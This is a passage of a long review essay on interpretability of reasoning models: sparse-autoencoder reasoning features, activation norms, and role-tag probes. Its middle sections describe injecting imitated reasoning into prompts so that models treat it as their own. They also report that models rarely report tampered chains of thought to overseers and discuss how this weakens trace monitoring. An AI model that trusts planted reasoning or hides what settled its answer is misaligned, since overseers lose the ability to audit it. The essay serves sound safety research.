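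The researchers also looked for the source of the jump among the attention heads, the units that run in parallel within a layer's attention part. They ran the same prompt with an open thinking block and with an empty one, swapped the output of one head at a time between the two runs, and measured how far the final layer's activation shifted. On short prompts, one head in layer 2 accounted for nearly the whole shift. This head attended to the first token of the text, except at the blank line just after the end-of-thinking tag, where it attended to that blank line.

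This head looked like the switch between reasoning and answering. Adding vectors built from each of its two states showed promise as a way to force reasoning or answering on short mathematical prompts. But the vectors stopped working on longer prompts, and the head no longer stood out in the exchange test. This is a good reason to be cautious about simple mechanisms found on a narrow set of prompts. The head was also responding to a piece of formatting next to the tag, which suggests that its signal had little to do with reasoning itself.

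### Thinking and non-thinking runs of Qwen3

A reasoning trace and the answer that follows it are different stages of one response. Instead of comparing them, researchers can give a model the same question twice, once with thinking and once without. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, an ICML spotlight paper, using Qwen3 models of several sizes and questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

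They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for every layer. For each feature, they computed its average activation over the tokens of the thinking response minus its average over the non-thinking response, and called the features with the largest differences reasoning features. This is the same difference in means, applied to features instead of raw activations. The activation of the top five features in each layer was fairly low through the early and middle layers and rose sharply in roughly the last quarter.

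Training an autoencoder for every layer is expensive, so the team looked for a cheaper signal and settled on the *norm* of the activation, meaning its length as a vector. The argument for it is essentially Pythagoras's theorem. Suppose the average activation in a non-thinking response is $h_{\text{base}}$, and thinking adds a component $h_{\text{reasoning}}$ that is nearly perpendicular to it. Then

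$$|h_{\text{base}} + h_{\text{reasoning}}|^2 \approx |h_{\text{base}}|^2 + |h_{\text{reasoning}}|^2$$

so the extra squared length measures the size of the added component. In the last quarter of layers the team measured lengths of about 186 and 117 for the two parts, with a cosine of only 0.057 between them. Those figures imply that thinking lengthens the average activation from 186 to about 225. The five top features alone, added together, pointed almost the same way as the added component (a cosine of 0.87).

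The mathematics is sound enough, but it isn't specific to reasoning. $h_{\text{reasoning}}$ is whatever distinguishes the average thinking response from the average non-thinking one, and the formula would still hold if that difference were mostly self-talk. The plots also don't quite match the theorem, because they show the average norm of individual token activations, while the theorem concerns the norm of an average activation. The two can behave differently when activations point in many directions.

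Zhang and colleagues report that the norm and the reasoning features rise together across layers, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 in three Qwen3 models and a Llama model. Three entropy-based measures correlated negatively with the features in nearly every case. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because norms generally grow with depth in transformers, and any two quantities that both increase from layer to layer will have a high rank correlation. A comparison at a fixed layer avoids this problem and still supports the result. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, norms were consistently higher during thinking than during non-thinking responses.

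In Qwen3-8B, the tokens that most activated the reasoning features at layer 20 were largely mathematical, such as "polynomial" and "vector". At layer 30, they were mostly the connectives "but", "so", "thus" and "if". The team interprets this as the late layers controlling the flow of the argument. That may be right, since "but" often marks a turn in the reasoning, but these words are also typical of the style of reasoning traces.

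To test for causation, the team multiplied high-norm activations in the last quarter of layers by 0.1 and compared the effect on accuracy with that of shrinking the same proportion of randomly chosen activations. The results below are for Qwen3-14B, with about 1% of tokens affected in each of those layers.

| Benchmark | No change | Random tokens | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 66% | 43% | 30% |
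| GSM8K (word problems) | 96% | 90% | 86% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59% | 47% | 11% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 74% | 60% | 51% |

High-norm activations clearly matter, but it is less clear whether they matter for reasoning in particular. Multiplying by 0.1 takes more away from a long vector than from a short one, so targeting high-norm activations is also a stronger intervention than targeting random ones. In the team's worked example, shrinking the activations of 271 randomly chosen tokens out of 2,048 scattered stray words and foreign characters through the trace, but the model still reached the right answer of $120. Shrinking the activations of 91 high-norm tokens reduced the text to fragments. A model that can no longer write sentences will fail a mathematics test even if the intervention doesn't specifically affect reasoning. Repeating the experiment while a model writes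 an ordinary essay would help to show whether the effect is specific to reasoning.

In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues present the norm as the same signal as the sparse features, available without extra work. They are more careful in the paper, where they note that a token can have a large norm for reasons unrelated to the selected features, and that the total norm of a response largely reflects its length.

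The paper also covers DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where its reasoning features often did not clearly separate thinking from non-thinking runs until the final few layers. The case study found a gap between trace and answer tokens in the same model from about layer 5. These results are compatible because they measure different things. The case study tested whether the two kinds of token lie apart along a direction chosen to separate them, which they can do even when the difference is small. The Qwen3 team measured how strongly a few selected features responded in thinking runs compared with non-thinking runs. It is therefore too strong to conclude from the Qwen3 team's result that reasoning appears late in the network, or from the case study that it appears at layer 5.

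In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison at layer 13 of a distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Among the 20 most active features, thinking produced higher peaks than direct answering (about 75 against 60) but a lower average (9.0 against 11.7). They conclude that thinking relies on a few intense features, while direct answering spreads activity across more of them. However, they trained a separate autoencoder for each mode, on different amounts of text and with different settings. The two lists therefore could not share any features, and some of the contrast may come from the autoencoders rather than the model. The strongest thinking feature was almost equally active on easy and hard problems, which would be surprising if it measured reasoning effort. Suppressing the top three features also disrupted the formatting of formulas and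 final answers, so these features at least partly affect formatting.

### Four differences at once

A useful simplification is to treat the measured direction as a sum:

$$\delta = \delta_{\text{tag}} + \delta_{\text{style}} + \delta_{\text{position}} + \delta_{\text{stage}}$$

The last term represents the stage of the task, either still working or ready to report. Real activations may not be a simple sum of these terms, but even if they are, the experiment measures only the sum. Any four vectors with that sum fit the data equally well, and more prompts would only make the estimate of the sum more precise.

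Training makes the four change together. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that developers optimise the answer for people to read as a solution, while the trace only has to help produce it. So the tag, style and purpose of the text all change at the same point. The checks described above partly separate some of these but not others.

| Comparison | Tag | Style | Position | Stage of the task |
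|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer in one response | Differs | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| The same, comparing each token with itself | Differs | Differs, except word frequency | Differs | Differs |
| Trace and immediate answer | Differs | Differs | Similar | Partly matched |
| Thinking and non-thinking runs | Differs | Differs | Similar start, different length | Partly matched |

The stage is only partly matched in the last two rows because a model that skips the trace may reason in its answer, as Wang and colleagues found with Qwen3. Using the same question in both runs keeps the topic fixed, but both runs may still contain reasoning.

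Position and stage are practical concerns because activations carry information about both. For *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) trained linear probes to predict which tenth of a trace a token came from. On three small models, the probes were right 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell on traces longer than any in the training set, to about 13% in one model. The researchers warn that the probes may be picking up token position and typical trace length rather than progress on the problem.

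The jump in the case study may partly reflect the stage of the task, since the model is about to answer. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the same model with the original Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version. They asked all three to solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps and to put a marker before the final answer. They then trained linear probes on the activations just before each step and just before the answer marker. Even in the original model, which has had no reasoning training, a probe could pick out the moment before the answer. A direction for "about to answer" can evidently exist without any thinking tags.

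In the distilled model, the probe for the answer marker was more than 99% accurate at layer 0, compared with 93% in the original and 80% in the instruction-tuned version. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning training makes the model converge on its ending at shallower layers. Since very little computation has happened by layer 0, another explanation is that the distilled model tends to write the same token before the marker. Probes trained on the fixed format also recognised the moment before the answer in free-form solutions, with 92% accuracy at the best layer, whereas probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 59% across the steps. This makes it unlikely that formatting alone explains the results at deeper layers, though it could still explain the result at layer 0.

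Very high probe accuracy would not resolve the ambiguity either. The probes in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) distinguished three kinds of reasoning perfectly, but differences in format explained all of their accuracy.

Separating the terms requires combinations that ordinary responses don't contain, such as reasoning-style text under an answer tag. Swapping the texts in the case study created such combinations, but they were used only to measure log-probabilities. Projecting the activations for the swapped texts onto $\delta$ would have shown whether they depended on the tag or the text. Ye and colleagues address the same problem with probes, holding the words fixed and changing only the tag.

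## Probes trained on identical text under different role tags

Ye and colleagues trained their probes on 250 neutral passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long. They wrapped every passage in the tags for each of five roles: system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), user message, reasoning, final answer and tool output. A passage advertising a barbecue class, for example, would appear five times with exactly the same words, so a probe couldn't use wording or style to identify the tag.

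This gives 1,250 sequences, or about 1.28 million tokens, for each model. At each layer the researchers trained a logistic regression, extended from two classes to five:

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{s} e^{w_s \cdot h + b_s}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation of one token, and each role $r$ has its own weights $w_r$ and constant $b_r$. The *CoTness* of a token is the probability the probe gives to the "reasoning" role, meaning the model's own chain of thought. Userness, Assistantness, Toolness and Systemness are the corresponding probabilities for the other roles. The probe's inputs exclude the activations of the tags themselves, so it can identify a role only from the tag's effect on the activations of later tokens.

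The probes could also have used position to identify the tag. In some models, the final answer comes after a closed thinking block, which places it later in the sequence. To control for this, Ye and colleagues put random filler of varying length in that block and matching filler before the other roles.

### One conversation about tomatoes

The main test of CoTness uses a single conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes and then a follow-up question. The researchers ran it through the model three times, once with the correct tags, once with no tags, and once with everything wrapped in one pair of user tags. The table shows each kind of text's average score at the middle layer for the role it was originally written in.

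| Text and score | Correct tags | No tags | All tagged as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (CoTness) | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User messages (Userness) | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Answers (Assistantness) | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With correct tags, the user messages and answers had a CoTness of only 3% and 5%, so the probe works on real dialogue even though it was trained only on web text. The other two columns are more surprising, because the probe learned only the effect of tags but still identifies the reasoning when the tags are missing or wrong. Under the user tag, the reasoning text had an average Userness of just 2%.

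The five scores must sum to 100%, and there is no option for "none of these", so untagged text has to score highly on some role. But neither this constraint nor noise explains why it scores highly on the *right* role so consistently.

A bigger problem is that probabilities flatten out near 100%. Suppose only two roles are in contention and the exponent $w_r \cdot h + b_r$ is 6 higher for reasoning than for user, which makes the probability of reasoning 99.8%. If a user tag halves this lead to 3, the probability is still 95.3%. A tag can therefore have a substantial effect while the percentages stay nearly the same, and the exponents would be a better guide to the size of that effect.

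One conversation is also very little data, but the paper has other evidence on the same model. Ye and colleagues had another language model imitate gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and placed the imitations inside user messages across 313 prompts. The imitations averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for gpt-oss-20b's genuine reasoning in the same runs. When the other model rewrote the imitations in ordinary prose with the same content, CoTness fell to 29% and Userness rose from 3% to 63%. The imitations probably exaggerate the habits of gpt-oss-20b's real reasoning.

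The researchers also removed one aspect of the style at a time. Rewriting the clipped syntax as normal sentences lowered CoTness from 79% to 42%. Replacing only the phrase "The user", which often opens gpt-oss-20b's traces, lowered it to 65%, while changing "we" and "us" to other pronouns made little difference (75%). This model's traces often begin with "The" directly after a tag, and the tokenizer gives that "The" a different token from one with a space in front. Only the token without the space strongly raises CoTness. The score can therefore depend on superficial details, some of which are by-products of the tags.

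### Four models and two hundred conversations

For a larger test, Ye and colleagues took the user messages from 200 real conversations and had each of four models write its own replies. They compared the correctly tagged conversations with versions wrapped entirely in tool tags. If the probe scores depended only on the tags, Userness would have dropped to about 0% and Toolness would have risen to about 100%. The results for the user messages were as follows.

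| Model | Userness, user tag | Userness, tool tag | Toolness, user tag | Toolness, tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

The tool tag affected the models' answers even less, leaving them with 85% to 98% Assistantness. On this measure, style clearly has a larger effect than the tag in all four models. However, the tag lowers Userness by 3 to 12 points and raises Toolness by 6 to 15 in every row, so "the tag is ignored", the paper's description of the tomato conversation, is too strong.

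This replication also measures only how the probes respond to user messages and answers, not to reasoning. The corresponding result for CoTness comes from gpt-oss-20b alone, which may be a favourable case. In their later write-up, Ye and colleagues note that linear probes separated user text from answers well in every model they tested, but separated thinking tags cleanly in fewer of them, and that gpt-oss-20b was especially good for all roles.

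All four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters (learned weights). In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the method to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. They used it to distinguish prompts containing inserted instructions from harmless ones, with overall AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.77. This is some evidence that role probes pick up something useful in other models. However, they measured Systemness rather than CoTness, and the newer models are no larger than the earlier ones.

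### Whether tag and style share one representation

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model does not represent "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" separately, and that both activate one feature meaning roughly "this is my reasoning". In a footnote, they weaken this to "same up to overlapping linear projections". The experiment supports only the weaker claim.

Suppose a reasoning tag shifts activations by (1, 5) and reasoning style shifts them by (4, −3). If the second coordinate also varies widely from word to word, a probe trained on single tokens will rely mostly on the first. The tag then raises the probe's score by 1 and the style raises it by 4, so style looks like a stronger version of the same signal, even though the two shifts point in different directions, with a cosine of −0.43. Reasoning text averages (5, 2) with its tag and (4, −3) without it, so removing the tag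 lowers the probe's score only from 5 to 4. Averaging the second coordinate over many words would easily distinguish the two cases.

A model could hold the true tag in this way, in directions that the probe doesn't use, and attention is well suited to collecting information from many tokens. One could check by training a new probe to recover the tag from text in which every style appears equally often under every tag. If the probe succeeded on reasoning-style text under a user tag, the model would still have the information, and the failure would be in how the model uses it. Ye and colleagues trained their probes only on neutral text, where tag and style never conflict.

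Another of their results shows how hard the probes are to interpret. They stripped the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens into each. Ordinary text near the start scored close to 100% Systemness, while the real system prompt scored only about 5%. They take this to mean that the model infers the system role from position, which may be right, since system prompts normally come first. But a model needs to represent position for many other reasons, and the probe's system direction might overlap with that representation.

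The security tester Owain Mogford independently replicated the main experiments with gpt-oss-20b and found the same pattern, though it was weaker at the layer Ye and colleagues had used (about 67%, against 87% at an earlier layer). About 95% of the difference in activations between reasoning-style text and its plain rewrite lay outside the probe's role directions, which gives a rough idea of how much style overlaps with those directions.

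The 95% alone makes the overlap between style and tag look smaller than it is. The five roles define a four-dimensional space within the model's 2,880-dimensional activations, so a randomly chosen difference would have about 0.14% of its squared length in that space. If Mogford's remaining 5% is also a share of squared length, it is about 36 times what chance would give. Style and tag are evidently related in this model, but most of the difference between reasoning style and plain prose lies outside those four dimensions, so "one feature" is a poor description.

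There is also direct evidence that role tags affect a model's predictions on identical text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the same responses as assistant turns, as user turns, and without chat formatting. They measured the *entropy* of its next-token predictions, $H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token. Entropy was lowest under the assistant tag. Since the text was the same, the model must have retained and used some information about the tag. The experiment used answers rather than reasoning, but the result is consistent with the abrupt change in activations at the end-of-thinking tag reported in the DeepSeek case study.

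Mogford tested whether models act on the quantity that the probes measure, but the results were inconclusive. Steering gpt-oss-20b along the probe's reasoning direction had very little effect on its willingness to act on imitated reasoning. But steering along a direction built specifically to separate cases where the model had gone along with the text from those where it had refused also had very little effect, so the test hadn't been shown to be capable of detecting one. Replacing the activations of the whole passage did change the model's behaviour, but so did a random change of the same size. The test also covered only 16 prompts and one model.

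Charles Ye, posting as charlescye, agreed that the probe directions are measurements taken downstream of the model's role feature. Some early steering results looked good but turned out not to be robust. Ye instead defends the causal claim by analogy with instrumental variables in economics. If researchers change only the cues about who is speaking, and both the role reading and the model's behaviour change, then perceived role is probably what links the cues to the behaviour.

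The argument assumes that those cues affect behaviour only through perceived role, but they might also make a passage look more like an instruction, regardless of who wrote it. Ye accepts that the case is weaker for reasoning, because rewriting the style of reasoning changes many things at once. In Mogford's data, CoTness no longer predicted the model's behaviour once style was held fixed. This would be expected if CoTness mostly measured style, but Ye attributes it to CoTness varying too little within each style.

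### Whether a model can recognise its own reasoning

If style can outweigh the tag, a model might mistake an imitation for its own reasoning. But the model's predictions could provide another clue. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If someone else supplies that token, the model can in principle compare it with those probabilities. An imitator who copies the style but doesn't have the model's weights can't easily match the predictions.

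Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested something like this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The experimenter inserts an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asks whether the model meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 normally answers that it was an accident. But if the experimenter also adds a vector representing "bread" to the activations before the word appears, the model tends to accept the word as intended. The visible text is identical in both cases, so the difference must come from the earlier activations, not from style.

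This is good evidence that models contain some information about authorship, but it falls well short of showing that they recognise a reasoning trace. The inserted text was a single odd word, and the effect was clearest in the two most capable models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In a related experiment, those two models noticed and named a concept added to their activations only about 20% of the time. The paper calls such abilities "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

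Asvin G. and Lindsey found a weaker but more general signal. They had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Every model's predictions had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models' answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Models that had only been pretrained (trained to predict text, before any assistant training) did not show it. In OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training, the effect first appeared only under the assistant tag and later spread to text without the tag. The researchers trace part of the effect to an internal measure of how surprising the latest token was.

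However, low entropy on a model's own text is not quite self-recognition. Text that a model would have written is by definition fairly predictable to it, and a close enough imitation would be too. When the researchers asked models directly whether someone had inserted part of their response, the models could often tell, but they seemed to use a different mechanism, and only when the question required it.

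The most direct test on reasoning traces gave much less encouraging results. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four large open models: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking. They altered half of the traces, for example by deleting the second half of a trace, inserting an irrelevant step, or substituting another model's entire trace for the same problem. They then asked each model whether its trace had been changed. Accuracy was usually only a little above chance (50%), and often not significantly so. When the models weren't warned that the trace might have been altered, accuracy was at chance.

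The models generally did not notice when a trace came from a different model, nor were they generally better at spotting changes to their own traces than to other models'. Both would be expected of a model that recognised its own reasoning. When told that there was an irrelevant extra step, the models could often find it (from 43% of the time for gpt-oss-120b to 90% for Qwen), but they almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were noticing oddities in the reasoning, and would have noticed them whoever had written it. This fits Ye and colleagues' account rather well.

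Some closed models are better at recognizing thinking they didn't write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about trivial preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and supplied thinking that argued for the option the model doesn't normally choose. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the thinking as not its own about 35% of the time and never misidentified its own text. With the strongest prompting, the detection rate rose to 95%. For closed models, though, the supplied thinking had to go between thinking tags in the visible response, so the experiment didn't test the real reasoning channel.

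Style was again a major cue. Anthropic's models detected inserted thinking much more often when a different model had rephrased it. Detection was harder when the writer of the insertions had been given examples of the target model's own responses. In one set of agent transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident. Much of the apparent self-recognition is therefore noticing flaws in an imitation.

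Whether a model noticed tampering was also largely separate from whether it resisted it. When its thinking was tampered with, Claude Opus 4.5 returned towards its usual preference 49% of the time, and in about half of those cases it did not identify the text as foreign. In another 11% of all cases, it identified the text as foreign but followed it anyway. Models asked only to continue a tampered conversation almost never mentioned the tampering. An overseer therefore can't count on a model to report that part of its trace is foreign, even when the model could have correctly said so if asked.

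### Whether faithfulness is infeasible

This is a security risk because a model may give outside text in the right style the trust it gives to its user or its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues also conclude in a footnote that "faithfulness is infeasible" without role separation. They reason that a model that can't distinguish its own reasoning from inserted text can't safely trust that reasoning.

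The claim depends on a condition that is only partly met. Role separation is weak but not absent along the directions the probes measure, at least in the models tested. The experiments do not show whether the true tag is still represented elsewhere in the activations.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if the condition were fully met. If a model writes down an intermediate result and then uses it, its written reasoning is faithful for that step, even if the model would also have used a number written by someone else. Most runs also contain no inserted imitation reasoning that could be confused with the real trace.

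If anything, faithfulness is easier to study when a model readily accepts text it didn't write. Napa and colleagues point out that tests that edit a reasoning trace depend on the model not noticing the edit, since a model that noticed might guess what the test is for and change its answer for that reason.

The footnote matters more for agents, which read web pages, files and other models' output. If some of that material resembles reasoning and the model treats it as a conclusion already reached, part of the process behind the answer is outside the trace. An overseer who reads only the trace may then think it complete, even though it omits what settled the answer. But overseers have an advantage over the model, because their software records which tag every token came under. They can have the monitor read the tool output as well, and perhaps treat a mismatch between the tag and the probe's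 output as a warning.

Ye also worries about the opposite problem, that models will rely too little on their own reasoning. According to the write-up, the newest closed models mostly resist imitated reasoning, but they seem to do so by treating reasoning in general as suspect ("this doesn't sound like my thinking") rather than by perceiving roles correctly. In the LessWrong comments, Ye suspects, based on anecdote, that heavy adversarial training (training on attempts to mislead the model) teaches models to stop relying on their chain of thought, so that their behaviour follows their stated reasoning less closely.

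If the suspicion is right, it is a more serious threat to monitoring than the one in the footnote, because it would apply to ordinary traces with nothing inserted. The threat is probably limited on hard problems, because a model that needs its trace as working memory can't disregard what it wrote without redoing the work. The 49% of cases in which Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference involved questions that need no working out, so it could answer them without using the trace. Some decisions that overseers care about, such as whether to cheat on a test, may be more like those questions than like competition mathematics.

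One way to test whether adversarial training makes a model rely less on its own reasoning is to replace its trace, before and after training, with another that the same model wrote for the same question, ideally one that reached a different answer. If the final answer followed the substituted trace less often after training, that would be evidence that the model had come to rely less on its reasoning. Editing the original trace would be less conclusive, because a model that ignores an edit may discount all reasoning or may only have detected the edit, whereas a substituted trace would be in the model's own style.

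## Sparse features selected on reasoning text and tests that try to refute them

An autoencoder learns its features without labels, but researchers pick out the ones related to reasoning by comparing reasoning text with other text. Differences in style or subject matter can therefore mislead researchers, as with role probes.

### Choosing features by contrast

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set out the usual procedure, contrastive selection, and then try to refute its results. They run a model on reasoning texts and on ordinary texts, and record each feature's highest activation anywhere in each text. Each feature's score is the gap between the two sets of texts, relative to the spread within them:

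$$d = \frac{m_{\text{reasoning}} - m_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

Here $m_{\text{reasoning}}$ and $m_{\text{other}}$ are the averages of those highest activations over the two sets, and $s$ is their typical standard deviation within a set. This ratio, Cohen's d, measures the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The features with the highest d become the candidate reasoning features.

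The ranking favours features that are active in many of the reasoning texts, whether or not they track reasoning. Suppose one feature detects backtracking perfectly, with an activation of 1 in the 10% of reasoning passages where the writer abandons an approach and 0 everywhere else. Its d is about 0.47. Another feature responds only to the word "so", which appears in half of the reasoning passages and 5% of the others. Its d is about 1.17, so it ranks far above the backtracking feature.

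Some studies add a causal test. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein extracted features from two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, as they worked on GSM8K problems with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They then swapped a small set of features from the step-by-step runs into the direct-answer runs. This significantly raised the log-probability of the answer in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one. The larger model's features influence its output, but possibly by making the context look like a worked solution.

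### The case for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) make a fuller case in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using equal amounts of ordinary chat and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces.

Instead of comparing whole texts, they started from words. They looked for words that were much more frequent in R1's traces than in reference solutions to the same problems, and settled on ten that signal uncertainty, reflection or exploration. They then scored every feature by how much of its activity falls near those words:

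$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = p_i^{\text{near}} \, H_i^{0.7} - p_i^{\text{far}}$$

Here $p_i^{\text{near}}$ is feature $i$'s share of all feature activity in a window from two tokens before each of the ten words to three tokens after it, and $p_i^{\text{far}}$ is its share everywhere else. $H_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when the feature responds equally to all ten words, so a feature that detects only "wait" scores lower. The team took the 200 highest-scoring features, read the passages that activated them, and kept 46 that seemed to reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

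The score selects features that are active near reasoning words, so the selection alone proves little, and the case rests on a steering test. The team steered the model with each of the 46 features, adding it at twice its maximum activation, and measured accuracy on MATH-500. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 reduced it by no more than 2 points, and the other eight reduced it by up to 4. The team then tested the nine best features, along with one that shortened the traces, on further benchmarks.

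The best of the ten features raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four problems on a benchmark with only 30. The team had mostly picked the ten for doing well on another benchmark. Six of them beat the unsteered model on all three benchmarks, which is harder to attribute to chance, but the published table doesn't compare them with random features.

Accuracy gains also did not always come with longer traces. The feature that lengthened traces most, by 14% to 21%, improved accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. The feature with the largest gain on AIME made traces slightly shorter on every benchmark, so it does not work simply by making the model think aloud for longer.

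Galichin and colleagues also checked whether the features exist before reasoning training. They trained an autoencoder on the original Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary text, then trained it further on the reasoning model, on reasoning text, or on both. They counted each of the 46 features as present if the new autoencoder had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

| Autoencoder trained on | Share of the 46 features present |
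|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Original model, reasoning text | 4% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning text | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

This is the best evidence in the paper against a purely lexical explanation. The original model presumably also represents the word "wait" when it reads a trace, so a feature that only detects that word should have appeared in the second row. However, the 46 features came from an autoencoder trained on the reasoning model and reasoning text, so a match was most likely in the last row. Even there, the method missed at least 40% of the features, so it can easily miss them elsewhere. The team acknowledges that the threshold could miss a feature whose direction had rotated during training.

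### Three criteria and an injection test

Ma and colleagues start by defining what a genuine reasoning feature must do. It must activate reliably on reasoning text and much less on other text. It must not activate on non-reasoning text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore". And it must stay active on paraphrases that preserve the reasoning's logic.

These criteria separate style from content, but they don't test how a model represents reasoning as it does it. The models were only given existing texts, so the features show how a model represents reasoning that it reads. Only one of the six, the distilled DeepSeek, is a reasoning model.

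The reasoning texts came from two collections, one of traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini for 1,000 hard mathematics problems and the other of about 6,000 shorter traces on subjects ranging from arithmetic to database design. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a collection of web pages, books and papers. Every piece was at most 64 tokens long. The main experiments covered seven combinations of model and layer with each collection, and further models and ranking methods brought the total to 22 configurations. The team selected the 100 highest-scoring features in nearly all of them.

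In the first test, the researchers found the tokens that most strongly activated each feature in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into 500 passages of ordinary text. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the front, scattering them through the passage, or inserting a short phrase. They compared the results with the same passages left untouched, again using Cohen's d, and graded each feature on the method that affected it most.

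In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the inserted tokens, counting every effect (d) of 0.2 or more. With 500 passages in each condition, the standard error of d is about 0.06 or less, so chance would rarely produce an effect of 0.2, even with eight attempts. Most of these effects are probably real, but some are slight. Between 23% and 66% of the features showed large effects. The results vary a good deal between models, as a selection shows.

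| Model and layer | Mathematics traces: large effect | Any effect | General traces: large effect | Any effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23% | 45% | 33% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 63% | 90% | 47% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46% | 77% | 25% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 37% | 83% | 26% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 8% | 46% | 6% | 43% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2% | 56% | 1% | 43% |

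In the two Gemma 2 models, hardly any features responded strongly to a few tokens. The autoencoders for Gemma 2 are a different set from those for Gemma 3, so the difference in results might come from the autoencoders as much as from the models.

The paper also reports the activations themselves for Gemma-3-12B at layer 22. Inserting a few tokens into ordinary text raised the median activation across all 100 features from 26 to 69, a little over a third of the way to the 144 measured on reasoning text. The mean rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on reasoning text, but a few very active features dominate it.

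A response to inserted tokens also doesn't prove that a feature represents only those tokens. If a model has learned that "wait" usually comes before a change of approach, a feature that represents backtracking might well become somewhat active at a stray "wait". The test shows that the token is sufficient to raise the activation. Testing whether the token is necessary requires reasoning text that avoids it.

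### The search for counterexamples

The second test covers the features that had not responded to insertion. The main experiments had 364 of these, and the researchers examined 248, taking at most 20 from each configuration. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and passages that most activated a feature and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then tried to write non-reasoning text that would activate the feature, and to paraphrase the activating passages so that they no longer would.

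To count as a success, a non-reasoning text had to produce more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original passages, and a paraphrase had to produce less than 5% of it. Gemini wrote five of each per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three successes of each kind. This usually took one or two rounds. Gemini then reached a verdict based on the evidence.

It judged none of the 248 features genuine and was highly confident that 236 were explained by something else. It also rejected all 117 features examined in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma 2 models. It was least certain about the one reasoning model, where it was highly confident about only 14 of the 20 features from the mathematics traces.

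The paper prints all the counterexamples for one configuration, Gemma-3-4B with the general traces, and many of them are convincing. One feature fired on the opening "First, I need to", just as strongly in "First, I need to wipe the table" as in a division problem about marbles. It did not fire on a paraphrase that solved the same problem without that opening. Another feature fired on the word "to" in phrases expressing a purpose. An overseer who used either feature to detect reasoning would flag recipes and miss arithmetic written in plain prose.

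Other examples are weaker. In one piece of "non-reasoning" text, a narrator works out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes. In another, a driver checks which tyre looks low. Both are simple practical reasoning, and a good reasoning feature arguably should respond to them. Some paraphrases have the opposite problem. One turns a passage in which the writer decides which ethical issues to consider into a single sentence stating where the main risks lie. It keeps the conclusion but not the deliberation, so a feature that tracked deliberation should not activate on it.

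### A small steering test

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with the three features that ranked highest on the mathematics traces, using the same formula and strength as Galichin's team.

| Feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
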